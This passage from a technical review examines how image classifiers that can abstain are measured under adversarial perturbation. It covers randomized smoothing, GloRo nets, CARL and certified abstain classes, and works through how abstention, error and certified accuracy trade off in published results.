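An abstention rate alone doesn't measure a classifier's quality, though. A classifier that always abstains has a rate of 100% and never makes a mistake. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes an algorithm with a threshold that makes it more cautious. If the threshold is too strict, the algorithm answers "don't know" even for natural images and becomes useless as a classifier.

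When a published certified accuracy curve for randomized smoothing drops to zero at CERTIFY's largest radius, the certified-wrong rate does too, so the abstention rate jumps to 100%. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call these drops "certified accuracy waterfalls".

### How much abstaining can improve accuracy

Suppose a classifier that always answers has accuracy p, and then starts to abstain on a share a of the images. Its selective accuracy can't exceed p/(1 − a). It reaches this limit only if it would have misclassified every image it abstains on.

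*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) applies this limit to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 59.5% accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255. The classifier abstained on the 2% of test images whose correct label was most uncertain. The limit was 0.595/0.98, or 60.7%, and accuracy under attack on the remaining images reached 60.4%. Only about a sixth of the abstentions were therefore on images the classifier had labeled correctly under attack, so label uncertainty was a good guide to which images to abstain on.

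Abstention was a poorer guide to errors on unmodified images. Excluding the 2% of images on which the classifier abstained raised accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3%, but accuracy would have reached 91.5% if all of those images had been misclassified. Even perfectly chosen abstentions on 2% of images can't help much when the classifier fails on 40% of images under attack.

### Networks with a built-in "not certified" answer

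Some networks have the rule for the first curve built in. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds a class meaning "not certified" to a network's output and calls the result a GloRo net.

Suppose the ordinary network gives its highest score, y_j, to class j. For every class i, let K_i be a Lipschitz constant for that class's score. The score of the extra class is

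y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·r over all classes i other than j

The score y_⊥ is what the strongest rival to class j would have if an attacker with strength r lowered class j's score and raised the rival's as far as possible, and both changes were counted as gains for the rival. If y_⊥ is higher than y_j, the network abstains. Otherwise, no change of size up to r can alter the original network's answer.

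For example, suppose cat scores 1.4 and dog scores 1.1, with both K values equal to 1. At r = 0.1, the extra class scores 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3, so the network predicts "cat". At r = 0.2, it scores 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5, so the network abstains. The prediction changes at r = 0.15, where the extra class ties with cat at 1.4.

The K values don't depend on the image, so the developer computes them once after training, and the extra score then takes almost no computation. A GloRo net certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. The GloRo net's speed makes it practical to abstain on uncertified images in use. "Not certified" is never the right label during training, so training penalises the network for refusals as well as errors.

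One CIFAR-10 network has 77.0% standard accuracy, and 58.4% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Its abstention rate at that radius could be anywhere from 18.6% to 41.6%, because these two figures don't show how many of its errors are certified. The network abstains on the 18.6% of images that it classifies correctly but can't certify. It also abstains on any uncertified images among the 23.0% that it misclassifies without a perturbation.

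A later paper makes the full calculation possible. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, list certified accuracy and rejection rate side by side at the same radius. They also test a relaxed kind of GloRo net, which may answer with a small set of classes if no change within the radius can alter the set. Such an answer counts as right if the set contains the image's label. Subtracting their two figures from 100% gives the certified-wrong rate:

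| Dataset | Largest answer allowed | Certified accuracy | Abstention rate | Certified-wrong rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | one class | 74.9% | 20.4% | 4.7% | 94% |
| EuroSAT | three classes | 90.8% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | one class | 28.1% | 64.0% | 7.9% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | five classes | 36.0% | 56.2% | 7.8% | 82% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | one class | 22.4% | 63.9% | 13.7% | 62% |
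| Tiny-ImageNet | five classes | 27.7% | 44.7% | 27.6% | 50% |

EuroSAT consists of satellite pictures of ten types of land use, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

The one-class networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet both abstain on about 64% of images. When they do answer, the CIFAR-100 network is wrong about 22% of the time and the Tiny-ImageNet network about 38%, a difference that their abstention rates alone don't show.

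Leino and Fredrikson present the relaxed networks as an improvement, with fewer rejections and higher certified accuracy. On EuroSAT this is clearly right, since certified mistakes fall too. On Tiny-ImageNet, abstention falls by 19.2 points, but certified accuracy rises by only 5.3. Certified mistakes rise by the other 13.9 points, doubling to 27.6% of inputs, even though an answer of up to five classes has more chances to include the right one. Part of the difference may come from training, because the one-class figures for this dataset are taken from the earlier GloRo paper. Still, half of the relaxed network's certified answers don't contain the right class, and readers have to subtract the published certified accuracy and abstention rate from 100% to find this out.

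An overall abstention rate can also hide large differences between classes. The one-class EuroSAT network abstains on 20% of all images but on 39% of those labelled "highway". Many of these highway images show a road through farmland or beside houses, so a second class fits them almost as well. The three-class network certified 72% of the highway images that the one-class network abstained on.

### Why abstention rises and then falls under attack

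The second curve uses a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 and an image with two possible classes, A and B. The correct class, A, gets 95% of the noisy copies, which gives a certified radius of 0.411. The classifier runs PREDICT with 100 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001, so a class needs at least 67 votes to win. Otherwise, the classifier abstains.

An attacker now moves the picture by an ℓ2 distance ε in the most damaging direction. For the worst possible base classifier, the share of noisy copies that still go to A is

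Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.95) − ε/0.25 )

The chances of each outcome follow from the binomial distribution:

| Strength ε | Share of copies for A | Right answer | Abstains | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | almost always | almost never | almost never |
| 0.2 | 80% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | almost never |
| 0.3 | 67% | 56% | 44% | almost never |
| 0.41 | 50% | under 0.1% | about 99.9% | under 0.1% |
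| 0.5 | 36% | almost never | 70% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 23% | almost never | about 1% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 6% | almost never | almost never | almost always |

The classifier abstains only in the middle of this range, where the vote is close. As the attack gets stronger, A's share falls from 95% towards one half and abstentions begin. When A's share drops below one half, B takes the lead. Once B reliably gets at least 67 votes, PREDICT returns B just as it returned A at the start, because the test measures agreement among the noisy copies and doesn't use the correct label.

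The classifier's abstention rate is near zero both at ε = 0.2, where nearly every answer is right, and at ε = 0.8, where almost every answer is wrong and about 94 out of 100 votes go to the wrong class. A tester who stopped at ε = 0.41 would see abstentions replace right answers with hardly any errors, and might conclude that the classifier detects attacks and declines to answer.

With a real base classifier, abstentions and errors may begin at larger perturbations than in this worst case, or perhaps not at all, so measuring the curve for a real network requires attacking it.

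### The width of the uncertain band

A's worst-case share of the votes is Φ((R − ε)/σ), where R is the certified radius. If PREDICT needs roughly a share v of the votes, it abstains more than half the time when ε is within σΦ⁻¹(v) of R. With 100 copies this distance is about 0.107, so PREDICT mostly abstains at strengths between about 0.30 and 0.52. With 1,000 copies, 553 votes are enough and the range shrinks to between 0.38 and 0.44. More copies narrow the range but don't remove the peak in abstention, since a picture exactly at the boundary still splits the vote evenly.

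The same calculation roughly predicts how often PREDICT abstains without an attack (ε = 0). It should abstain on images with a radius below about 0.107 for 100 copies, 0.033 for 1,000 and 0.010 for 10,000. If radii near zero are spread evenly, the abstention rate should fall by a factor of about three at each step. Cohen and colleagues found close to this pattern with their ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25, which abstained on 12%, 4% and 1% of unmodified images.

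Over a whole test set, each picture has its own peak at its own radius, and the abstention rate under attack is the average of all these curves. The average can be flat while accuracy collapses. Suppose the classifier is right on every unmodified picture and the certified radii are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. In the worst case, with 100 copies:

| Strength ε | Right answers | Abstention rate | Wrong answers |
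|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 62% | about 27% | about 12% |
| 0.4 | about 37% | about 27% | about 37% |
| 0.6 | about 12% | about 27% | about 62% |

The abstention rate stays at 27% as the attack gets stronger, although wrong answers become about five times as common. The rate is constant because the classifier starts abstaining on new images as fast as it starts misclassifying others on which it had abstained. A plot of abstention rate against attack strength is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate beside it.

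### Attacking a classifier that answers only when certified

The certified accuracy and abstention curves are related when someone attacks a classifier that answers only if it can certify its prediction at radius r. Suppose a GloRo net labels a picture correctly with a certified radius R larger than r. Moving the picture by a distance d reduces that radius by at most d, so the net still answers correctly for any change up to R − r.

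The classifier gives a wrong answer only if it certifies the perturbed image for a wrong class at radius r. The ball of radius r around that image then contains only the wrong class. It can't overlap the ball of radius R around the original image, which contains only the right class, so the attacker must change the image by at least R + r. With R = 0.4 and r = 0.141, the classifier answers correctly for changes up to 0.259 and can't answer wrongly for changes below 0.541. Between those two values, it either answers correctly or abstains.

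PREDICT's requirement of 67 votes works much like a required radius of 0.107, except that chance affects whether it is met. In both cases, a stricter rule makes the classifier first abstain at a smaller perturbation and first answer wrongly at a larger one.

Abstaining near the boundary has the same effect for other classifiers. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) uses a simple baseline in which an adversarially trained network abstains within a set distance of its decision boundary. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) considers a case where every image lies at least three-quarters of ε from the boundary and the classifier abstains within a quarter of ε. The classifier is then right for all changes up to half of ε and never wrong for changes up to ε. Without abstaining, it could be wrong from three-quarters of ε onwards.

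Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, for two-class problems, an abstaining classifier can become more robust only by performing worse on unperturbed inputs. This holds however one chooses the region in which the classifier abstains, and their tests on MNIST showed the same trade-off with ten classes.

Lecuyer and colleagues plotted selective accuracy under such an attack. Their smoothed CIFAR-10 network classified an image only when its certified ℓ2 radius was above 0.05 or, in a second test, above 0.1. At 0.05, it classified more than 60% of the images, and 93.9% of its predictions were correct. Under attack, its predictions were correct up to 10 percentage points more often than those of an adversarially trained network. At 0.1, it classified fewer images, but a larger share of its predictions were correct.

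The comparison favours the smoothed network, because the other network had to answer every image, including the hard ones. The advantage also disappeared at an attack strength of about 1.0, as expected from the R + r rule, since a certificate at radius 0.05 adds only 0.05 to the distance an attacker must cover.

### Strength used and strength allowed

The rise and fall in the table for a single picture depends on the attacker using the full strength ε. An attacker allowed changes up to 0.8 could stop at 0.41 and make the classifier abstain almost every time. If the tester counts an image whenever any change up to ε makes the classifier abstain, the abstention rate cannot fall as ε grows, because every change allowed at a small ε is still allowed at a larger one. An abstention rate under attack therefore depends on whether the attacker was trying to cause abstentions or wrong answers.

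Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search on CCAT, an earlier method that trains a network to have low confidence on perturbed images and rejects low-confidence answers. On MNIST, it rejected only 1.82% of unmodified test images. Against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4, it avoided wrong answers on 75.50% of images, with rejections of perturbed images not counted as errors. But for 99.30% of the test images, the search for rejections found one caused by a change no larger than 0.02.

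Their own method, CPR, runs a short PGD attack on each incoming image and abstains if the answer changes. With an adversarially trained network, it failed on 9.6% of MNIST images at the same strength, counting only wrong answers and refusals of unmodified images as failures. Also counting refusals caused by changes of up to 0.04 raised this to 9.8%, so nearly all the refusals an attacker could add required larger changes.

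## How much of the lost accuracy is abstention rather than error?

The CIFAR-10 classifier that Cohen and colleagues smoothed with σ = 1.00 labels 47% of unmodified test images correctly and either abstains or errs on the other 53%. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that CERTIFY abstains on 29.5% of images with this classifier, which leaves about 24% with a wrong answer.

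In smoothing papers, accuracy at radius 0 counts every abstention as a failure. When it falls, the classifier may be making more mistakes, abstaining more often, or both.

### More noisy copies, fewer abstentions

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, and sorted the results by the number of noisy copies n:

| Noisy copies n | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy among the answers |
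|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |

(One sentence in their appendix gives 4% abstention for 10,000 copies. The table beside it and the main text both give 1%, and 4% is the figure for 1,000 copies.)

Going from 100 copies to 10,000 cuts abstention by 11 points, of which 4 become right answers and 7 become wrong ones. The extra copies therefore raise accuracy slightly but make the average answer less reliable.

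They also compared each answer with the class predicted most often across 100,000 noisy copies of the image, as a stand-in for the true prediction of the smoothed classifier g. Mismatches round to 0% in every row. The wrong answers are therefore errors by g itself, and drawing more copies can't correct them.

With 100 copies, PREDICT abstains on roughly a quarter of the images that g gets wrong, but on only about 6% of those it gets right. One would expect this if close votes tend to happen on hard images. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a user loses little accuracy by stopping at 100 copies, which takes 0.15 seconds per image instead of 15.

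### More noise, more abstentions

Raising σ has a much larger effect. Súkeník and colleagues split the results of Cohen and colleagues' method at four noise levels:

| Noise level σ | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Accuracy among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 82% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 78% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% | 66% |

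These appear to be CIFAR-10 results with the usual settings of n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. To the nearest percentage point, the accuracies match a set that Salman and colleagues list for Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the abstention rates are close to those they measured with these settings. Every figure is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a sample of 500 images.

Between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00, accuracy falls by 34.2 points. Abstention rises by 25.2 points and errors by 9.0, so abstention makes up 74% of the loss and error 26%. The proportions vary somewhat from step to step:

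| Change in σ | Accuracy lost | Share from abstention | Share from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.25 | 6.6 points | 73% | 27% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 9.6 points | 83% | 17% |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 18.0 points | 69% | 31% |

With 500 images, each rate has a margin of error of up to about four percentage points, so the differences between the steps may be due to chance. The overall split is more reliable. In Salman and colleagues' figures for the full CIFAR-10 test set, abstention accounts for 72% of the accuracy lost between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.00, and error accounts for 28%.

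Súkeník and colleagues suggest that abstention may cause even more of the accuracy drop than misclassification. That is right as a count, but the classifier wouldn't necessarily regain three-quarters of the lost accuracy if it had to answer, because many of its forced answers would be wrong.

In the ImageNet experiment, PREDICT correctly classified about 4 in 11 of the images it stopped abstaining on. If the same proportion held here, about 9 of the extra 25.2 points of abstention would be images the classifier would otherwise have got right. With those counted as correct, accuracy would still fall by about 25 points as σ rose, so abstention would account for only about a quarter of the loss. This estimate is rough because the dataset and the abstention rule are both different, and the true proportion could be well above or below 4 in 11.

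### Why noise makes CERTIFY abstain

Súkeník and colleagues attribute the abstentions to CERTIFY's shortcut of using 1 − pA as its bound on the runner-up's probability. As noise increases, the votes on an image's noisy copies spread across more classes. CERTIFY abstains when the leading class has less than half of the votes, even if every other class has far fewer.

The shortcut would make almost no difference if the remaining votes all went to one runner-up, as Cohen and colleagues found was typical. The leading class would then always have at least half the votes. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY would abstain mainly when the leading class's share was between 50% and about 50.5%, or when it picked the wrong class from its first small sample. That could hardly happen on 29% of images, so most abstentions at σ = 1.00 probably come from votes split among three or more classes.

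They propose two remedies. One is to estimate a separate upper bound on the runner-up's probability. CERTIFY would then abstain only when this bound reached the lower bound on the top class's probability, which they expect to be very rare. The two bounds would have to share the same failure probability, so each would be slightly looser, but with 100,000 copies the difference is small.

The radius gained depends on how the remaining votes are split among the other classes. Suppose that at σ = 1.00 the leading class has 45% of the votes. If the runner-up has 30%, the theorem gives a radius of 0.20. If the other nine classes share the remaining 55% equally, the radius is 0.71. CERTIFY currently abstains in both cases. A separate bound on the runner-up's share could raise certified accuracy at radii well above 0, provided the leading class is correct.

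Their other remedy, which they call almost free, is to draw more noisy copies when deciding on the class. This helps with close votes and wrong first guesses, but it doesn't help CERTIFY when the leading class has only 45% of the vote, because that share stays below one half however many copies are drawn.

### Errors that better sampling can't remove

Noise also changes which class g predicts. If the base classifier assigns a class only to a small, enclosed region of possible images, most noisy copies of an image in that region may land outside it. As σ grows, the region where g predicts that class shrinks and can disappear.

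Súkeník and colleagues restate a theorem by Mohapatra and colleagues that limits how much noise such a region can survive. Suppose there are K classes and D colour values, and the class's whole region fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius b. The region then vanishes at the latest when

σ = b · √(K/D)

For CIFAR-10, √(10/3072) is 0.057, so a region inside a ball of radius 10 has vanished by σ = 0.57.

Mohapatra and colleagues also measured accuracy for each class, using networks trained on noisy images. At σ = 0.12, accuracy on cats, the worst class, was 67%. At σ = 1.00 it was 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68%. Some of the drop for cats may be due to abstention, but if the region classified as cat has shrunk, estimating the vote more precisely would often just confirm the wrong class.

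Súkeník and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by giving each image its own noise level. They based it on the average distance to the 20 nearest training images, reasoning that isolated images lie further from a decision boundary and can tolerate more noise. On CIFAR-10 this made no significant difference to standard accuracy. At a base level of σ = 0.50, accuracy was 67.3% with varying noise and 67.4% with constant noise, averaged over eight runs.

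Their theory helps explain why. A certificate that allows the noise level σ to vary must cover nearby images with different values of σ, and in high dimensions even a small difference makes the proof fail. For a CIFAR-10 image with pA = 0.999, the certificate can't extend to any image whose σ is less than 95.3% of the original image's. The noise level therefore can't drop sharply near a decision boundary, where less noise would help most.

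### What adversarial training does to the split

Salman and colleagues tried to improve the base classifier instead. Their training method, SmoothAdv, searches for a small change to each training image that lowers the network's average probability for the right class over several noisy copies. It then trains the network on noisy copies of the changed image. This raised certified accuracy at every radius they tested, and they report that it also made abstention much rarer.

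Their abstention table compares the best classifier of each kind at each radius, and these often have different noise levels. At radius 1.5, the noise-trained classifier has σ = 1.00 and abstains on 29.5% of images, while the SmoothAdv classifier has σ = 0.50 and abstains on 4.7%. Noise training at σ = 0.50 abstains on 15.2%, so more than half of the difference comes from the lower noise level.

Comparing classifiers with the same noise level isolates the effect of training. Each error rate below is 100% minus the accuracy and the abstention rate. The σ of each SmoothAdv classifier follows from its accuracy and the radius it certifies.

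| σ | Training | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise | 77% | 8.0% | 15% | 25% at radius 0.75 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 75% | 3.0% | 22% | 48% at radius 0.75 |
| 0.50 | Noise | 66% | 15.2% | 19% | 8% at radius 1.5 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 53% | 4.7% | 42% | 29% at radius 1.5 |
| 1.00 | Noise | 47% | 29.5% | 24% | 7% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 44% | 13.2% | 43% | 18% at radius 2.0 |

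SmoothAdv reduces abstention at all three levels of σ, but it also reduces accuracy on unmodified images, so errors rise by more than abstention falls. At σ = 1.00, abstention drops by 16 points and errors rise by 19. Accuracy on the images where the classifier does not abstain falls from 67% to 51%.

A likely reason is that SmoothAdv trains the network to assign the same class to nearly all noisy copies of an image. A large certified radius requires this consistency, which accounts for the much higher certified accuracy. But the network may also become consistent on images it misclassifies, and CERTIFY then returns a wrong class where it would previously have abstained. These classifiers are the ones with the best certified accuracy at a particular radius, so milder training might cause fewer errors.

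Abstention and errors can fall together. At radius 0.25, the best SmoothAdv classifier is right on 85% of images, abstains on 1.7% and is wrong on about 13%. When Salman and colleagues pretrained the network on ImageNet and added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training data, accuracy rose to 91%, abstention fell to 1.0% and errors fell to about 8%.

At radius 2.0, which requires σ = 1.00, the same additions lowered abstention only from 13.2% to 11.6%. Accuracy fell from 44% to 41%, and errors rose to about 47%.

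### Abstaining on part of an image

In all these measurements, the classifier abstains on a whole image. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, consider an attacker who can change everything inside a small patch of the image. Their base classifier sees one narrow part of the image at a time and can either vote for a class or abstain on that part. The class with the most votes wins.

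If a patch can touch at most k parts, the attacker can move at most k votes from the leading class to another, so a lead of more than 2k votes certifies the answer.

Suppose a picture of a handwritten digit has 28 parts, of which 16 show enough to identify the digit and 12 are blank, and a patch can touch 6. A base classifier that must always answer might label every blank part "1". The right digit would then lead by only 4 votes, 16 to 12, but the certificate requires a lead of more than 12. If the classifier abstains on the blank parts, the right digit leads by 16 votes to 0 and the certificate holds.

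This kind of abstention should help most when many parts of the image are blank, which is common around a handwritten digit and rare in a photograph. These abstentions don't count towards the abstention rate, because the classifier can still return an answer for the whole image.

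## Should abstaining count as a success or a failure?

Certified accuracy counts every abstention as a failure. Much of the work on classifiers with an abstain option uses a more lenient rule that counts abstaining as a failure on an unmodified image but a success on a perturbed one. The two rules can rank two classifiers in opposite orders.

### The two rules in formulas

Write g(x) = ⊥ when the classifier abstains on x. Strict robust accuracy at strength ε is

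S(ε) = (1/n) · #{ i : g(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Robust accuracy with abstention is

T(ε) = (1/n) · #{ i : g(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and g(xᵢ + δ) is yᵢ or ⊥ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

T(ε) is never below S(ε), and the two are equal for a classifier that always answers.

Suppose a second version of the classifier in the ten-image example answers only when it can certify its answer at radius 0.25. As with a GloRo net, a right answer with a radius R above 0.25 then can't become a refusal for changes up to R − 0.25, or a wrong answer for changes below R + 0.25. At ε = 0.5, the radii guarantee these scores:

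| | Always answers | Answers only when certified at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on unmodified images | 80% | 60% |
| Strict robust accuracy, S(0.5) | 40% | 20% |
| Robust accuracy with abstention, T(0.5) | 40% | 60% |

Under the strict rule, the abstaining classifier must stay right throughout, which requires a radius of at least 0.75. Only two of the correctly labelled pictures have a radius that large (1.2 and 0.9). Under the lenient rule, it must label the original correctly and avoid a wrong answer afterwards, which requires a radius of only 0.25. Six pictures meet that requirement. The abstaining classifier therefore does better than the one that always answers under the lenient rule, but worse under the strict rule.

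Papers that use the lenient rule usually split it into two rates. Natural error is the share of unmodified images that the classifier gets wrong or refuses. Adversarial error is the share for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer, with refusals not counted. Laidlaw and Feizi propose minimising

natural error + λ · adversarial error

where λ sets how much the developer cares about attacks. In the example, the classifier that always answers has a natural error of 20% and an adversarial error of up to 60%. For the abstaining version both are at most 40%. With λ = 1 they tie at 0.8, and with a larger λ the abstaining version wins. But a classifier that refuses everything scores exactly 1 whatever λ is, so above λ = 1.5 it beats both. The penalty for refusing unmodified images therefore discourages blanket refusal only if λ isn't too large.

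### Abstaining near the decision boundary

Let γ be the distance from the decision boundary within which Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline abstains. They give each image a signed margin, which is its distance to the boundary, with a minus sign if the network gets the image wrong. If F(t) is the share of images with a signed margin below t, then

natural error = F(γ)

adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

The bound holds because a change of size d can move the signed margin by at most d. The baseline gives a wrong answer only where the signed margin is below −γ, so an attacker limited to changes of size ε can succeed only on images whose signed margin starts below ε − γ. Raising γ increases natural error and lowers the bound on adversarial error.

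Exact margins are infeasible to compute for large networks, so the baseline works like CPR. It attacks each incoming image with strength γ and abstains if the classifier's answer changes. Running an attack for every prediction takes a lot of computation. The method is also only as reliable as the attack, so the results below are measured under attack, not certified.

Their alternative, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains a network with an extra "abstain" output. On unmodified images, the training loss rewards only the right class. On perturbed images, one version of the loss is

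−log( p_y + p_a )

where p_y is the probability the network gives to the right class and p_a the probability it gives to abstaining. Suppose a perturbed cat gets 10% for "cat" and 80% for "abstain". Ordinary adversarial training would impose a loss of −log 0.1, or 2.3. CARL's loss is −log 0.9, or 0.1, so the network has little reason to change. Another version multiplies −log p_y by −log p_a, which is also small when either probability is near 1.

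On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, they report these results (the CARL rows use the multiplied loss):

| Classifier | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Baseline, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Baseline, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
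| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

The baseline fits the theory well. At γ = 8/255, its natural error is 50.3%, close to the predicted 50.9%, which is the adversarial error of the network that always answers. Its adversarial error is 11.7%, below the predicted maximum of 22.9%.

CARL with λ = 1/2 is slightly better than the baseline at γ = 4/255 on both kinds of error. Wrong answers on unmodified images fall by more, from 7.0% to 1.3%. On MNIST, CARL more than halves the baseline's adversarial error at the same natural error.

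But the two separate rates don't determine T(ε). For the baseline at γ = 4/255, any picture it answers correctly is at least 4/255 from the boundary, so no change of up to 8/255 can produce a wrong answer. All of its adversarial errors therefore fall on pictures it had already refused or misclassified, and T(8/255) is about 62.9%, if the attack measures distances correctly. CARL has no such guarantee. Its adversarial errors could fall mostly on pictures it refuses or mostly on pictures it answers, so its T(8/255) could be anywhere from 37.5% to 64.4%.

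An abstaining network is also harder to test. The attacker has to find an image that the network misclassifies without abstaining, and a search that moves away from the right class may get stuck in the abstain region. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore used six attacks on CARL and counted an image as an error if any of them succeeded. For CARL with λ = 1/2, the strongest single attack produced an error of 22.3%. All six together produced 28.2%, and a seventh might well have raised the error further.

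### Abstain classes with a proof

Sheikholeslami, Rezaabad and Kolter gave a certified network an abstain class in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (2021). Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues extended that design to several abstain classes in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2023).

For an ordinary network, a certificate requires the right class to outscore every wrong class k throughout the allowed region. With an abstain class a, the requirement is weaker:

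max( score of y, score of a ) ≥ score of k, for every allowed image and every wrong class k

The right class can score higher than a wrong class in one part of the region, and the abstain class can do so in another. Suppose that, as a picture of a cat moves from one end of the region to the other, the lead of "cat" over "dog" falls steadily from 0.3 to −0.1, while the lead of "abstain" over "dog" rises steadily from −0.2 to 0.3. Neither lead is positive throughout, but their average rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The larger lead is never below the average, so "dog" never wins. The verifier therefore searches for a weighted average of the leads that interval bounds prove to be non-negative over the whole region.

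The training loss has three parts. The first penalises errors on unmodified images, and the second penalises failure to assign the right class to a worst-case perturbed image. The third uses the smaller of two losses for that perturbed image, one for the right class and one for abstaining, so it is low when the classifier abstains with high confidence.

A single abstain class may be too simple to catch perturbed images that lie on different sides of the ordinary ones. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data in which ordinary inputs cluster around 0 and adversarial ones around −10 and 10. A linear network with one abstain class can cut off only one side, and its error rate is about 34%. With two abstain classes, it can cut off both sides, at −5 and 5. They report an error rate below 10% for this case, and direct calculation gives about 0.5%.

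An extra layer could merge several abstain classes into one, but interval bounds loosen with every layer. In a test on 400 points, the verifier failed on 13 for a two-layer network with two abstain classes and on 21 for an equivalent three-layer network with one. However, adding abstain classes can cause what Baharlouei and colleagues call model degeneracy, in which several of the classes capture the same perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a small network did best with four abstain classes and did worse with ten than with one. Penalizing abstain classes that contributed too little fixed the degeneracy.

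These results are for a larger CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞ changes, with error rates converted to accuracies. β-CROWN is a slower, tighter verifier that splits the problem into cases.

| Strength | Network | Standard accuracy | Verified by intervals | Verified by β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | No abstain class | 49.5% | 31.6% | – |
| 8/255 | One abstain class | 44.4% | 36.4% | – |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes | 43.3% | 38.6% | 42.5% |
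| 16/255 | No abstain class | 31.0% | 21.9% | – |
| 16/255 | One abstain class | 33.6% | 32.1% | – |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes | 33.8% | 35.4% | 37.2% |

At 16/255, the verified accuracy of the network with several abstain classes is higher than its standard accuracy. Certified accuracy, as earlier sections use the term, cannot exceed standard accuracy. Here, an image counts as verified if, at every point in the region, the network either gives the right answer or abstains, so a network that abstained on every image would have 100% verified accuracy. Because the region includes the unmodified image, the network with several abstain classes must abstain on at least 3.4% of unmodified images that count as verified.

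The rows are also scored by different rules. A network without an abstain class gets no credit for abstaining, so its verified accuracy is strict certified accuracy. Some of the gain from 31.6% to 38.6% may come from images on which the network with an abstain class learned to abstain, but the published figures don't show how much.

The β-CROWN figure at 8/255 is doubtful. It implies that no attack can succeed on more than 57.5% of images, yet a PGD attack in the same paper succeeds on 60.3%. The two figures may come from different training runs, since the attacked network has a slightly different standard accuracy, or the attack count may include forced refusals. The interval figure of 38.6% is consistent with the attack result.

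### What a larger abstain region costs

Al Makdah and colleagues prove a trade-off theorem for two-class problems. They assume that the probability distribution of each class is known, model the attack as a change in those distributions, and keep the decision boundary fixed. Under these assumptions, enlarging the abstain region raises natural error and lowers adversarial error.

The proof compares errors inside the added region, where the classifier used to answer and now abstains. Unmodified inputs there that it used to classify correctly now count as natural errors, and those it used to misclassify still do. Perturbed inputs that it used to misclassify no longer count as adversarial errors. Natural error therefore rises only because the classifier abstains more often, and the share of unmodified inputs that it misclassifies can't go up.

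The result follows almost directly from the scoring rule, which penalizes abstentions only on unmodified inputs. It applies when one abstain region contains the other. If neither region contains the other, one can have lower adversarial error without having higher natural error.

One of their examples shows this. Each input is a single positive number x, and the two equally common classes have densities 1.5e^(−1.5x) and 0.5e^(−0.5x). The attack changes the rates 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.2 and 0.7. With the boundary at 1.10, where the original densities cross, the errors work out as follows:

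| Abstains for x between | Natural error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| never | 31% | 40% |
| 0.60 and 1.60 | 48% | 24% |
| 1.10 and 2.89 | 48% | 28% |

Both abstain regions cost 17 points of natural error, but the one that covers both sides of the boundary prevents more adversarial errors.

The theorem also does not cover the case where the developer moves the boundary and the abstain region together, which Al Makdah and colleagues list as an unanswered question. CARL moves both. Its boundary therefore differs from the baseline's, so its small lead over the baseline on both errors is consistent with the theorem.

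### An attacker whom only abstention can stop

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) study a different attacker in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the analysis of non-Lipschitz networks. A deep network first turns an image into a list of features, such as 512 numbers, and then classifies the features. In an ordinary network, a tiny change to the image can move the features a long way, so this attacker may move them any distance, but only along a random direction, or within a random subspace, that the attacker doesn't choose. The image's true class stays the same.

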